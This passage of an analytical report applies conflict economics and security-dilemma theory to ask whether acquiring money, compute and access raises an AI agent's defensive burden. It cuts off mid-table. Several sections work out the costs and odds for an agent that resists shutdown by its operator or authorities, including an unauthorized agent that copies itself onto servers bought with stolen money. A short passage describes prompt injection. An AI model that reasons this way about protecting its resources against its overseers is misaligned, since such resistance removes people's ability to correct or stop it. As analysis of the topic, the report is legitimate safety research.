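# Do acquired resources raise or lower an AI agent's defensive burden?

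## The question and how a defensive burden is measured

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by acting on software, accounts or markets. To do so it needs resources, including compute (processing capacity, usually on rented servers), money, and access, meaning the accounts, credentials and permissions that let it act on other people's systems. An agent that handles a company's purchasing might have a monthly budget, a login to the supplier database and a few hours of server time a day. Someone could take any of these away. The agent's defensive burden is the least it must spend to keep its risk of shutdown or of losing its resources below a set level. The question is whether that burden grows or shrinks as the agent acquires more resources.

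One can easily argue either that acquired resources lower an AI agent's defensive burden or that they raise it. An agent with more money can pay for backups, spare servers and better security software. But the resources also need protecting. Each new account gives attackers another way in, and more money makes the agent a more attractive target for theft.

Scholars of international politics have long recognized that growth can make a state safer and also give it more to defend. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) lists large size, along with defensible borders, among the things that protect a state. It also observes that a state tends to expand again to guard what it has just gained. Jervis quotes the British statesman Arthur Balfour, who complained about the army's plans for the approaches to India: "I find there is a new sphere which we have got to guard." Once Britain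 held India, it had Russia for a neighbor and needed safe sea lanes, so it had to keep other powers from threatening first South Africa and later Egypt. The two observations are compatible, because an empire can be harder to destroy than a small country and also take far more to defend.

Writers on AI have mostly treated the two sides separately. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro started the discussion. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless something counteracts them. These drives include self-protection and resource acquisition. Omohundro explained both with a chess robot in a conference talk, later published as a transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009). An unplugged robot wins no games, so a robot built to win games has a reason to prevent the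 unplugging. His separate argument for resource acquisition was that nearly any goal is easier to achieve with more space, time, energy and matter.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he argues that agents with very different final goals would find some of the same means useful, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue those means. He again lists self-preservation and resource acquisition separately. Not everyone accepts the thesis in full. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* tests it with decision theory and finds that randomly selected desires do bias an agent, though toward particular kinds of choice, such as those that leave less to chance. That dispute, like the later theorems on power-seeking, concerns whether agents will seek resources at all. If some do, and also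 protect themselves, it remains open how acquiring resources changes their defensive burden.

Bostrom comes closest to an answer. He notes that an agent could use extra resources for backup systems or perimeter defenses. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet would have reason to harvest resources from beyond it to strengthen the defenses around home, and this could continue indefinitely despite steeply declining returns. But his argument concerns a singleton, an agent with no significant rivals or opposition. It assumes that the thing being defended stays the same size however much the agent acquires, and that nobody contests the new holdings. Without those two assumptions, the conclusion doesn't follow. For agents that may face powerful rivals, Bostrom writes that strategic considerations complicate the question in ways nobody yet fully understands. That case is the relevant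 one for an agent working on the internet today, which has many other parties around it.

### Three adversaries

It makes a large difference who is trying to take the resources.

An agent's operator (the company or person that runs it) can shut it down, and so can authorities such as police, courts and regulators. They act because they want the agent to stop, and its resources may be worth nothing to them. A police force could sensibly spend 5 million dollars stopping an agent with 50,000 dollars in its accounts.

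Thieves who want the 50,000 dollars have no reason to spend more than that to steal it, and if one target looks expensive, they can try another.

Rival agents are other AI agents with a use for the same resources. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) expected such systems to acquire what others hold "by trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder". A rival that can buy server time has less reason to steal it, though. Omohundro also points out that acquiring resources early keeps others from using them. A rival can therefore gain from an agent's loss even when it captures none of the resources.

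Real attackers don't divide neatly into thieves and authorities. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, sorts cyberattackers into nation-states, criminals, terrorists, hacktivists (who attack for a political or social cause), thrill seekers and insiders. Criminals are mostly thieves in the sense used here. A nation-state can act as an authority when it enforces its laws and as a thief when it steals designs from a foreign company. Hacktivists and thrill seekers break into systems as thieves do, but they resemble authorities in that the value of what they could steal doesn't limit their effort.

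This report considers the adversaries separately because a defense against one can be useless against another, or even help it. Encrypting a disk hinders a thief but doesn't stop an operator who owns the machine from turning it off. Copying the agent's files to five more servers makes a shutdown harder but gives a thief five more places to steal them from.

### The price of attack against the price of defense

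How much defense an agent needs depends partly on how much attack each dollar of defense can offset, which scholars of war call the offense-defense balance. Lynn-Jones (2001), in *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?*, reviews four competing definitions, the simplest being the amount a state must invest in offense to offset an adversary's investment in defense. Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, also use a ratio, dividing the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If an attacker must spend $3 million to overcome $1 million of defense, the balance is 3. A higher number is better for the defender, which is why Lynn-Jones remarks that "defense-offense balance" would be the more precise name.

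"Overcome" doesn't specify how often the attacker has to win. Lynn-Jones addresses this with a thought experiment set at the US Army's training center at Fort Irwin, California. A defending commander gets a fixed sum to spend on weapons and troops and has to hold a position. The attacking commander's budget rises with each exercise until the attackers win every time, or 70 percent of the time, or 90 percent. Any of these thresholds would work as long as it stays the same from year to year. An AI agent's defensive burden applies the same method to the defender's budget. It is the amount the defender has to spend to hold the attacker's success rate at a fixed level.

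The connection between the two quantities is a short division. If an attacker is prepared to spend *A* and the balance is *k*, the defender needs

*D* = *A* / *k*.

If an attacker has *A* = 30 to spend and the balance *k* is 3, the agent needs to spend *A*/*k* = 10 on defense. New resources can change *A*, because a bigger prize draws a bigger effort or because a growing agent alarms the authorities. They can also change *k*, because a new resource may be a weak point through which an attacker can reach the rest, or may make all the agent's resources easier to guard. The formula assumes, for simplicity, that the balance is the same at every scale. Contest success functions, which are formulas that turn both sides' spending into a chance of winning, don't need that assumption.

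Nobody can look up *k* for an AI agent. Lohn repeats an old rule of thumb for ground wars, that an invading force must be three times the size of the defending one. Many people believe that attackers have the advantage in cyberspace, but Lohn finds no consensus, and the cost estimates for offensive cyber operations that he and co-workers once collected vary by a factor of a million. Lynn-Jones thinks the military version of *k* probably cannot be measured directly. He compares it to inflation, which economists measure with an arbitrary basket of goods because it at least shows the trend.

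An agent also need not have a single value of *k*. An operator with the administrator's password can stop the agent in a minute, however much was spent on its firewalls, so the balance between the two is close to zero. A thief might need months to get past the same firewalls.

In *Some simple systems would be very harmful*, Omohundro (2013) considers the ratio from the attacker's side, as a question about enforcement. He reasons that a system with too little matter or energy cannot defend itself at all, and that an attacker with a large enough multiple of the defender's resources wins because it can assign a sufficiently strong subsystem to each small part of the defender. Between these extremes, there appears to be a range in which a defender holds out for long periods against a stronger opponent. He gives no figure for the multiple and says it will be important to find one. On this picture,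 a system's safety depends on its size relative to its adversary, so a system that doubles in size while its adversary quadruples becomes less safe.

A second idea from the same field is the security dilemma, which Jervis defines as many of the means a state uses to increase its own security decreasing the security of others. An agent that copies itself to extra servers to guard against hardware failure also becomes harder for its operator to stop.

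### Burden, burden share and marginal burden

"Does the burden go up?" can mean at least three things, and the answer for the same agent can depend on which is meant. The terms below are labels coined for this report.

The *absolute burden* is the amount of resources an agent must devote to defense over a fixed period, such as a year. The *burden share* is that amount divided by the resources the agent holds. The *marginal burden* is the extra defense that one more unit of resources requires.

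The table shows three possible results for an agent that holds 100 units of resources, needs 10 of them for defense, and then acquires another 100. The numbers only illustrate the arithmetic.

| | Holdings | Required defense | Burden share | Marginal burden | Left for other uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 10 | 10% | – | 90 |
| Defense rises to 15 | 200 | 15 | 7.5% | 0.05 | 185 |
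| Defense rises to 30 | 200 | 30 | 15% | 0.20 | 170 |
| Defense rises to 120 | 200 | 120 | 60% | 1.10 | 80 |

If required defense rises to 15, the agent spends more on defense, but defense takes a smaller share of its budget. Both opening intuitions are then correct, but about different quantities. If required defense rises to 30, the burden has grown faster than the holdings, but the agent still has 170 units left to use, up from 90. Of these three cases, the acquisition does harm only when required defense rises to 120, because the agent then has 80 units left for its task despite owning twice as much.

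The burden share rises when the marginal burden is greater than the old share, which was 0.10 in this example. The amount left over falls when the marginal burden is greater than 1, meaning that a new unit takes more than one unit to defend. If the marginal burden is between 0.10 and 1, defense takes up a larger share of the agent's resources, but the agent still has more left over than before. A rising burden share therefore does not by itself show that growth is bad for the agent.

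The bottom row depends on the adversary's motives and on how exposed the new resources are. Suppose the balance is 3 and the only adversary is a single thief who values the resources as much as the agent does. The thief will not spend more than 200 to get 200, so a defense of about 67 is always enough. The requirement would rise to 120 if the adversary ignored the value of the loot and was ready to spend 360, as an authority might be. It would also rise to 120 if an attacker still had only 30 to spend but the new resources were so exposed that *k* dropped from 3 to 0.25. So a thief who only wants to profit will not produce the worst outcome for an accumulating agent unless the balance is already much worse than 3.

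The marginal burden can also be negative. If acquiring a second server in another city means that no single break-in can destroy the agent's work, the total spending needed to stay below the set level of risk may fall.

Small agents need separate treatment because some defenses require a minimum amount of resources. Suppose adequate protection takes at least 10 units and the agent holds 8. Its burden share is 125 percent, so it cannot defend itself. This is the situation of Omohundro's system with too little matter or energy. If the agent grows to 20 units and the requirement stays at 10, the share drops to 50 percent. The intuition that resources provide protection is strongest in this case, but the case is a poor guide to an agent already well past the minimum.

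### What the burden leaves out

The defensive burden is easy to confuse with three other quantities that also tend to grow with an agent's holdings.

Running costs are what the agent would spend on its resources if it had no adversaries, such as server rent, electricity and bank fees. Some spending serves both operation and defense, such as a backup that protects against disk failure and sabotage. Only the part the agent would drop if all its adversaries disappeared counts as defense. Some of the defensive burden isn't monetary. Omohundro notes that a system left in peace would keep its hardware compact to minimize communication delays, while a system in a conflict would spread itself out. The lost speed is part of the burden, as are the everyday nuisances Lohn mentions, such as remembering thirty passwords or working in a facility cut off from the internet.

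An agent that has met its burden still faces some risk, because the definition allows it. If the set level is a 5 percent chance of losing everything in a year, an agent with 100 units has an expected loss of 5 units. Doubling its resources to 200 units raises the expected loss to 10 but may leave the burden unchanged. Lowering the acceptable chance from 5 percent to 1 percent, by contrast, raises the burden even if the agent gains no resources.

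This is also why the burden differs from what an agent spends on defense. Omohundro expects a rational system to divide its resources so that the last unit given to each part contributes equally to the system's goals. Such a system would choose its own level of risk and might change it as it grew. A rich agent that spends little on defense may have a low burden or may be accepting a large risk, and we can't tell which from its spending alone.

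The burden also depends on the value of the resources, which can differ between the agent and an attacker. A login to a payroll database may be worth almost nothing to an agent that uses it once a month to check a job title, but a good deal more to a thief. The thief's valuation drives the attack, so an agent can carry a heavy burden for something it hardly needs.

### A key, a wallet and a data center

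The definitions should work on actual holdings, and three examples put some strain on them.

An access key is a string of characters that lets software act within an account. Suppose an agent has borrowed one from the company that issued it. If a thief copies the key, the agent can still use it until the issuer notices strange activity and cancels it for everyone. "Losing a resource" therefore has to include losing exclusive control, or the theft itself would not count as a loss. The issuer can also cancel the key whenever it likes. Against this adversary the burden has no finite value, because no amount of defense brings the risk below the set level. The agent can only avoid giving the issuer a reason to cancel, or hold spare keys, which also need guarding.

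A cryptocurrency wallet is also a secret string, the private key that authorizes transfers. Whoever has the key can move the coins, and usually no bank can reverse the transfer. The same equipment can guard the key whether the wallet contains 1,000 dollars or 1 million, so the marginal burden of money is near zero if the risk stays the same. But the burden is whatever keeps the risk constant, and if the larger balance attracts abler thieves, equipment that was good enough for 1,000 dollars no longer is. Whether larger balances do attract abler thieves is a factual question that the definition doesn't settle.

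A data center, by contrast, is a building full of servers with its own power and cooling, which nobody can copy or quickly carry off. Much of its protection consists of fences, guards and a security staff. These cost about the same when another row of machines is added, so the burden share should fall as a site fills up, although a second site would need its own fence. The authorities know the address and can have the power cut. The marginal burden against thieves is therefore low, while hardly any private spending could meet the burden against authorities. An average of the two would describe neither, so the burden has to be stated for a given resource and a given adversary.

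### Who pays for the defense

Most agents do not buy all of their own protection, although the examples so far have assumed that they do. Lohn points out that the target of an attack and its defender can be different entities. An organization may get its antivirus software from one company and its protection against floods of junk traffic from another. Software developers issue patches, and governments share warnings and sometimes disrupt attacks in progress. The quality of an agent's protection also depends on the organization that hosts it. Large organizations can keep skilled defenders on watch around the clock, which small ones cannot afford, but large organizations have also often been the targets of sophisticated and enduring attacks.

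An authorized agent is one that holds its resources with its operator's permission. The operator's security staff guard its credentials, and if someone steals its funds, the operator can call the police and sue. The total cost of defending the agent may therefore be high while the agent's own share is close to nothing. An authorized agent has no defensive burden against its operator, because its permission does not extend to resisting shutdown. If it spends resources on resisting, it is using them without permission and is to that extent no longer authorized.

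An unauthorized agent holds its resources without permission. An example is an agent that has copied itself to a server it rents with stolen money. It cannot report a theft, so robbing it is less risky than robbing a company, and it cannot enforce a contract in court. Institutions that would protect it if it were authorized are among its adversaries. The hosting company, for example, would help an authorized agent keep intruders out, but has a reason to evict this one. The same agent can be authorized to hold some resources and not others, as when it has permission to use its budget but not a password it came across and kept.

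An agent's own defensive burden can rise sharply when it loses permission to hold its resources, even if it acquires nothing new. Suppose, for illustration, that defending 100 units of resources against thieves takes 10 units, of which the operator and public institutions supply 9 and the agent 1. If the operator withdraws its permission and the agent keeps the resources, the agent must supply all 10 units itself, plus whatever it takes to hold off the operator and the police. Its own burden has then risen more than tenfold. A comparison between a poor agent and a rich one therefore means little unless both hold their resources on the same terms.

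## Whether richer parties must spend more on defense

Suppose two parties hold their resources on the same terms, with no police to call, and one of them gets richer. To work out whether it has to spend more on protecting itself, economists who study conflict have a standard method. They treat fighting as one use of resources among others and ask how much each side would choose to devote to it.

### Turning spending into a chance of winning

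The basic tool is the contest success function, which comes in several forms. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006), in *Economics of Conflict*, describe this one as the workhorse of the field:

*p*₁ = *F*₁ᵐ / (*F*₁ᵐ + *F*₂ᵐ)

Here *F*₁ and *F*₂ are what the two sides spend on fighting, and *p*₁ is the first side's chance of winning, or the share of the prize it gets. The exponent *m*, the decisiveness of the contest, measures how strongly a lead in spending affects the outcome. Equal spending always gives even odds. A side that spends twice as much as its opponent wins two times in three if *m* is 1, and 16 times in 17 if *m* is 4.

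Given an acceptable risk, the formula also yields the offense-defense balance *k* (attack spending divided by defense spending). To keep a thief's chance of success at 10 percent, an agent must spend nine times as much as the thief if *m* is 1, so *k* is 1/9. If *m* is 4, it needs to spend only about 1.7 times as much, and *k* is about 0.58. Higher decisiveness therefore reduces the spending needed for a given level of safety, if the defender can afford to outspend the thief.

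The formula treats attacker and defender alike. Garfinkel and Skaperdas also give a version that weights the two sides' spending differently. Grossman and Kim used this version in 1995 to separate offense from defense. A defender with a weight of 0.75 wins three times out of four when both sides spend the same.

In all these versions the odds depend on the ratio of the two sides' spending, so 20 against 10 is the same contest as 200 against 100. The economist Jack Hirshleifer objected in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (1989) that a side that spends nothing then loses everything to an opponent who spends a cent. Under a ratio rule, peace is therefore never stable, because if neither side is armed, either could take the whole prize by spending almost nothing. His alternative makes the odds depend on the difference in spending. An undefended side then keeps something, since even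 an unopposed victor has to find the spoils and carry them off. Both sides may spend nothing, or only one may. In one of his examples, one side values the prize at 400 and spends about 66, while the other values it at 100, spends nothing, and still gets about 7 percent.

Hirshleifer expected the ratio form to suit an open battlefield where everyone has full information, and the difference form to suit fights with refuges, poor information and tired victors. An AI agent on the internet, with accounts an attacker may not know about, looks more like the second case. To hold the attacker's chance of winning at a given level, the agent must spend a fixed multiple of what the attacker spends under the ratio form, but a fixed amount more than the attacker under the difference form. With the sensitivity Hirshleifer uses in his examples of the difference form, the agent must outspend the attacker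 by about 55 units to keep that chance at 10 percent, whether the attacker spends 10 or 1,000.

Nobody knows which form is right for AI agents. In 2006, Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimate of any such function, even for ordinary wars. They suggest that convenience explains much of the ratio form's popularity.

### A model of production and fighting

In *The Paradox of Power*, Hirshleifer (1991) used the ratio form to ask whether the strong grow stronger. Heley (2022) restates the model with computer code under the same title. In the model, each side divides a fixed stock of resources between productive effort and fighting effort. The productive efforts combine into a total income, and the fighting efforts determine how the two sides divide it. All income goes into a common pool that either side can capture, so a unit of fighting effort both protects a side's own output and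 takes the other's.

The easiest case has outputs that simply add up and a decisiveness of 1. Write *T* for the two sides' combined resources and *S* for their combined spending on fighting. The first side ends with

(*F*₁ / *S*) × (*T* − *S*).

Suppose it moves one more small unit from production into fighting. Its share of the pool rises by *F*₂/*S*² for each unit moved, and the pool is worth *T* − *S*, so it gains *F*₂(*T* − *S*)/*S*². But the pool also shrinks by one unit, of which it would have received *F*₁/*S*. It stops when the gain equals the loss:

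*F*₂(*T* − *S*) = *F*₁*S*.

The second side's condition is the same with *F*₁ and *F*₂ exchanged. Both conditions can hold only if *F*₁ = *F*₂, and then *T* − *S* = *S*. Half of the combined resources therefore go into fighting, and each side contributes a quarter of the total, however unequal their initial resources are.

The "however unequal" claim does not hold when one side has less than a third of its opponent's resources. That side has less than a quarter of the total, so it cannot spend that much. It spends everything it has, and the richer side chooses its best reply.

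The table applies this to an AI agent facing one rival agent that always holds 40 units. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates.

| Agent's holdings | Agent spends on fighting | Share of its holdings | Rival spends | Agent ends with | Rival ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 50% | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 60 | 25 | 42% | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 120 | 40 | 33% | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 200 | about 58 | 29% | 40 | about 84 | about 58 |

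So in the model, the richer agent spends more on fighting in total but a smaller share of its resources. The last two columns show that even when this share falls, the agent can keep little of what it gains. Between 40 and 120 units, each unit the agent acquires leads both it and its rival to spend another quarter of a unit on fighting. The two split the remaining half unit of extra output, so the agent loses by acquiring new resources if doing so uses up more than a quarter of their value. The rival's income, meanwhile, doubles from 20 to 40 even though it acquires nothing. By the third row, the rival produces nothing and lives off the agent's output.

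Once the rival has no more resources to put into fighting, it can't respond to the agent's growth by fighting harder, so the agent keeps much more of each unit it adds. Going from 120 to 200 units raises what the agent ends with by 44 units, or 0.55 for each unit added. An agent with 1,000 units would spend about 164 on defense and end with about 672.

An agent's spending can still differ from its defensive burden. If the set level of risk is an even chance, the two are equal in the first three rows, where the agent must spend 20, 25 or 40 units to keep its odds at 50 percent. In the last row, the agent chooses to spend 58 units, which raises its chance to 59 percent, though 40 would have kept it at 50. At this very high level of accepted risk, the burden therefore stops rising at 40 units, and an agent with 200 units has a burden share of only 20 percent.

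All of this applies even if nobody attacks. Garfinkel and Skaperdas note that arms can serve as a deterrent and a bargaining tool, and the bargaining model of war in political science starts with two sides that could divide a prize without fighting. A rival agent might settle for a payment, but how much it could demand would still depend on how it would do in a fight.

### The paradox of power and its limit

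Hirshleifer calls this result the paradox of power, in which poorer or weaker contestants often improve their position relative to richer or stronger ones. In the strong form, the two sides end up equal, as in the first three rows. In the weak form, the gap narrows but remains. An agent with 200 units starts with five times the rival's resources and ends with less than one and a half times the rival's income.

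The poorer side does well because it spends a larger share of its resources on fighting. Both sides compete for the same pool, and an extra unit spent on fighting wins each side the same amount from it. They therefore spend the same amount, which in the 120 case is a third of the agent's holdings and all of the rival's.

Higher decisiveness can reverse the paradox. If the agent still has 120 and the rival 40, but *m* is 4, the rival again spends everything. The agent spends about 55, which is 46 percent of its holdings instead of 33. That leaves it 65 units for production, and it ends with about 51 while the rival gets 14. Both sides end up poorer than they started, but the agent's lead grows from 3 to 1 to about 3.7 to 1.

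Conflict must be quite decisive for the agent to keep its original lead. With *m* at 3, the agent would end with about 2.6 times the rival's income, less than its original 3-to-1 lead. The strong form of the paradox also depends on adding the two sides' outputs together. Garfinkel and Skaperdas note that it need not hold when the two sides' work is complementary, meaning that each side's work makes the other's more productive.

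For AI agents, *m* probably varies by contest. A contest between two trading agents chasing the same mispriced share is very decisive, because the faster agent takes the whole trade even if it is only a millisecond faster. Break-ins that depend on an employee clicking the wrong link are less decisive, because even a well-funded defender will sometimes lose.

### What people do when they play the game

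In *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?*, Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998) ran 24 experiments with 279 subjects, who played Hirshleifer's game in pairs for money. Each subject divided an endowment between production and appropriation. Some kept the same partner throughout, and others got a new one at random each round.

The results overwhelmingly favored the Nash equilibrium, the pair of choices at which neither side could do better by changing only its own, over the cooperative outcome that would have earned the pair more. Duffy and Kim (2003), in *Anarchy in the Laboratory (and the Role of the State)*, also report that subjects in that study produced less when the contest formula favored appropriation, and that under some versions of the formula the gap in incomes became smaller than the gap in endowments, as the paradox predicts. Still, choices drifted somewhat toward cooperation.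 They were further from the equilibrium among fixed partners, and further in the sixteenth round than over the whole session, so people who meet repeatedly may learn to fight less.

Other experiments suggest that this drift can be large. Lacomba, Lagos and colleagues found that repeated interaction considerably reduced fighting in a version of the same game, because some groups stopped fighting altogether, often after a lot of it early on. In Clarke and Sopher's *Bargaining Power with Endogenous Surplus* (2017), subjects with different endowments bargained, and those who failed to agree entered a winner-take-all contest. Most subjects overprepared for the contest, but many then compromised even when fighting would have paid better.

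In all of these experiments, researchers give subjects a formula and observe how they respond. The results can support the claim that people react to such incentives roughly as the model predicts, but they can't show whether a real contest over money or servers follows the formula.

In Hirshleifer's model, an agent's wealth and the prize grow together, since everything the agent produces goes into the pool. Other work separates the two. The lecture notes *Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power* analyze a dispute over an outside prize of fixed value, where each side's other resources are safe. With equal skill and a decisiveness of 1, each side spends a quarter of the prize. If the prize is worth 80, both spend 20, whether the richer side owns 40 or 4,000. As the richer side's wealth grows, its burden stays the same and its burden share falls toward zero. Wealth affects the amount spent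 only when the poorer side has less than 20 to spend.

Baik, Chowdhury and Ramalingam (2019), in *The Effects of Conflict Budget on the Intensity of Conflict*, tested this prediction. In each of 25 rounds, groups of three students bid for 180 tokens, and each student's chance of winning equaled his or her share of the bids. All students forfeited their bids, whether they won or lost. In theory, each student should bid 40 tokens whatever the budget.

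| Budget per round | Predicted bid | Average bid | Average bid as share of budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 40 | 46.4 | 52% |
| 180 | 40 | 69.5 | 39% |
| 540 | 40 | 45.9 | 8% |

Bids rose with the budget, then fell in the richest group. Earlier experiments had mostly found more overbidding with larger budgets, but they rarely gave subjects budgets larger than the prize. Baik and colleagues explain the fall as a wealth effect, in which a prize of 180 means less to someone who already has 540. When they gave subjects the middle budget plus a fixed payment that couldn't be used for bidding, bids fell to about the level of the richest group.

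This shows that wealth can change how hard people fight even when it isn't at stake, though I would be wary of expecting the same from software. The result doesn't refute Hirshleifer, because the prize stayed the same and all three players in a group were equally rich.

 An agent with instructions to maximize revenue may value its millionth dollar exactly as much as its first, and then the wealth effect disappears.

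### When part of the output is safe

The fixed-prize case shows how much Hirshleifer's result depends on the common pool. Very little property is exposed that way. A company's purchasing agent is protected by a bank, a legal system and its operator's security staff, and a rival that outspends it on hacking doesn't thereby acquire its whole budget.

Suppose we change Hirshleifer's model so that each side can lose only half of its output. With a decisiveness of 1, each side's spending then falls from a quarter of the two sides' combined resources to an eighth. An agent with 120 units facing a rival with 40 would spend 20 instead of 40, and end with 80 instead of 40. In general, spending is proportional to the fraction of output that can be lost. If the agent's new resources were completely safe, acquiring them would add nothing to its defensive burden.

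Grossman and Kim developed models in which defense itself makes property partly secure. Duffy and Kim use a version of one. Everyone starts with one unit of time and chooses to be a producer or a predator. Predators spend all their time taking other people's output. Producers split theirs between production and defense, and together they keep the fraction

*f* = 1 / (1 + *θP*/*D*)

of what they make. *P* is the number of predators per producer, *D* is the ratio of defense to production, and *θ* measures how effective predation is. A producer that doubles both its output and its defense leaves *D* unchanged. Against a given ratio of predators, the burden therefore grows in step with holdings and the burden share stays constant, which is a less favorable result for the rich than Hirshleifer's.

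Predators in this model can also change occupation. If *D* is greater than *θ*, predation pays less than production and nobody chooses it. But a producer choosing for itself has no reason to defend that heavily for everyone else's benefit. With *θ* at 3.4, the value in the experiment, the predicted outcome is that 77 percent of people are predators, producers spend 77 percent of their time on defense, and everyone ends up with about 5 percent of what an undisturbed producer could make. If a government sets the level of defense for all producers, it chooses almost the same level, just high enough to make predation unattractive. Everyone then becomes a producer and gets about 23 percent instead of 5.

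Groups of ten subjects played this game for 30 rounds. Without a government, they came close to the predicted outcome, but producers frequently defended too little, which attracted too many predators. With a government, groups quickly and consistently reached the outcome with no predators. A hosting company that made every customer's agent meet a security standard could play a similar role. Each agent's burden would then depend partly on how well its neighbors defend themselves, and comparing one agent with one rival cannot capture this.

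### Incumbents and challengers

Some resources make it easier for an agent to keep what it already has. An agent that controls the administrator account on a shared server can lock others out with a few commands, while a challenger would need weeks to break in. Controlling the account clearly seems to lower the agent's defensive burden.

A richer party may not have to spend more on defense. *Unequal power and the dynamics of rivalry* (Mehlum and Moene, 2016) illustrates why with the children's game king of the hill. The child on top needs less effort to hold off the other, and whoever wins a round is on top for the next. A higher hill discourages the challenger because the climb is harder, but it also makes the top more worth having, since the winner gets the same advantage in later rounds. Raising a low hill makes the fighting worse, but when the hill is already very high, the challenger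 more or less gives up.

For two evenly matched players, Mehlum and Moene had earlier worked out where the waste is greatest. If *C* is the king's cost of effort relative to the challenger's, and *δ* is the weight that players put on the next round relative to this one, the worst point is

*C* = √((1 − *δ*) / (1 + *δ*)).

With *δ* at 0.9, this means the king's effort costs 23 percent of the challenger's. Fighting can therefore be as wasteful as the model allows even when one side has an advantage of more than four to one. Players who cared only about the current round would waste the most when evenly matched, as the standard one-round models predict.

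The 2016 paper adds players who differ in how well they can use the top position, and finds that a cost advantage can even leave the player who has it worse off. An experiment by Rosokha, Lyu and colleagues (2024) had a broadly similar result. Cooperation among the players broke down rapidly when the holder of political power had an advantage in the next contest for it.

The formula measures the combined waste of both sides, so it doesn't give the incumbent's own burden. Still, it undermines the assumption that a strong position must be easy to defend. The burden depends largely on whether a challenger that seizes the position can use it as well as the incumbent did. An administrator password works for whoever has it, while a good reputation with suppliers probably wouldn't transfer to the challenger.

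### Peace, war and the last party standing

*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, by Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, models two identical states that choose their arms and then decide whether to attack. To keep the peace, each needs enough arms to make attacking it not worthwhile. As attack gets easier relative to defense, each state needs more arms, and both get poorer even if they stay at peace.

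In war, by contrast, spending peaks when neither attacker nor defender has the advantage, because additional arms then do most to change the result. In the fixed-prize contest with a prize of 100 and a decisiveness of 1, each side spends 25 if equal spending gives even odds. If one side would win nine times in ten at equal spending, each spends only 9, whichever side has the advantage. Low defensive spending can therefore mean either that an agent is very safe or that its position is nearly hopeless.

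In the model, war can also end the need for military spending, because the loser disappears and the winner keeps its resources. Bressler and colleagues point to Japan, where warlords fought for more than a century until three unifiers conquered the country around 1600 and a long peace followed. They add that leaders have often expected a quick victory but ended up fighting for years in wars of attrition, and that states do best when defense is strong enough to keep the peace cheaply.

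The model assumes two identical states, so we can't use it to determine whether a richer state would need more arms. It does imply that acquisition could eliminate the defensive burden if no rival is left. Bostrom's singleton meets this condition by definition, because it is an agent without significant opposition. An agent that bankrupts a competing agent does not meet it, because it still faces thieves, its operator and the police.

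### Which adversaries the models describe

Hirshleifer's model fits a contest between two unauthorized agents fairly well. Neither can call the police, so much of what they hold is open to capture. Both can move compute and money between useful work and fighting, as the model requires. For example, the same server can process orders or scan for intruders. Access fits less well, since an agent can't turn a supplier login into a firewall. The assumption of a single opponent is also doubtful, because an agent that has outspent one rival may attract others with its larger holdings.

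Thieves resemble Grossman and Kim's predators more than Hirshleifer's rivals. They put little of their own output at risk, and they can switch to an easier target or another line of work. An agent that faces only thieves may need only enough defense to make robbing it unprofitable, however rich the thieves are.

The models fit authorities worst, because a regulator that wants to stop an agent isn't weighing production against fighting and won't limit its spending to a quarter of the combined resources. It also won't run out at 40 units, so the stage at which growth starts to benefit the agent in Hirshleifer's model may never come. If an authority is ready to spend 360 units and an agent puts all 200 of its own into resisting, the agent has a 36 percent chance of holding out when decisiveness is 1. When decisiveness is 4, a level that greatly favored the agent against the poorer rival, its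 chance is about 9 percent.

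## Access: how each new account or system adds something to defend

Every new account or system gives attackers another place to try, so access doesn't fit well into the contest models, which treat an agent's holdings as one prize behind one line of defense. Security engineers call the full set of these places the attack surface. Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, estimates its size from exposed services, reachable interfaces, software dependencies, the complexity of code and settings, and the level of privilege.

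A purchasing agent might start with one login to a supplier database. Its operator then gives it an email account, a second server and a tool that reads invoices. A thief can now steal the email password, break into the server through a flaw in its software, or hide instructions to the agent in an invoice. Hiding instructions this way, known as prompt injection, works because AI agents sometimes follow commands in the material they process. Lohn gives the example of an attacker who gets trading bots to push up the price of particular stocks by planting such text in a common data source.

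The ratio form of the contest success function gives a sense of how this adds up. Suppose a thief has 1 unit to spend, decisiveness is 1, and the agent wants to keep the thief's chance of success at 5 percent. With one account, it must spend 19 units. With ten accounts, and no way of knowing which one the thief will pick, it must spend 19 on each, or 190 in all. The thief is no richer than before, and the tenth account may be nearly worthless, but the burden has grown tenfold. (The numbers are illustrative, and they assume that each account needs its own protection. One program that watches all ten would cost less.)

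New access also connects accounts and systems that used to be separate. Faghani models an organization as a network in which a break-in at one system can spread to others, most easily through shared administrator credentials, unrestricted network connections or the right to deploy software. If an agent uses the same password for a calendar and a payment account, it has to defend the calendar as carefully as the payment account.

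### Gaps first, then full coverage

A wall along half a border barely hinders an army that can march around it, so a wall along the whole border is worth far more than twice as much. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) uses this example to introduce the general question of what happens when attacker and defender both invest more.

Their model of cyberattacks concerns zero-days, which are software flaws that the developers and users don't know about. Let *N* be the number of flaws in the defender's systems, and let *A* and *D* be the effort that attacker and defender put into finding them. One unit of effort finds one flaw on average. The expected number of flaws that the attacker finds and the defender misses is

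E[*S*] = min(*N*, *A*) × (*N* − min(*N*, *D*)) / *N*.

The first factor is the number of flaws the attacker finds, which can't exceed *N*. The rest is the chance that the defender has missed any given one of them. With 10 flaws and equal effort on both sides, the formula gives these results:

| Effort on each side | Flaws the attacker finds | Share the defender missed | Flaws left to the attacker |
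|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 80% | 1.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 0% | 0 |

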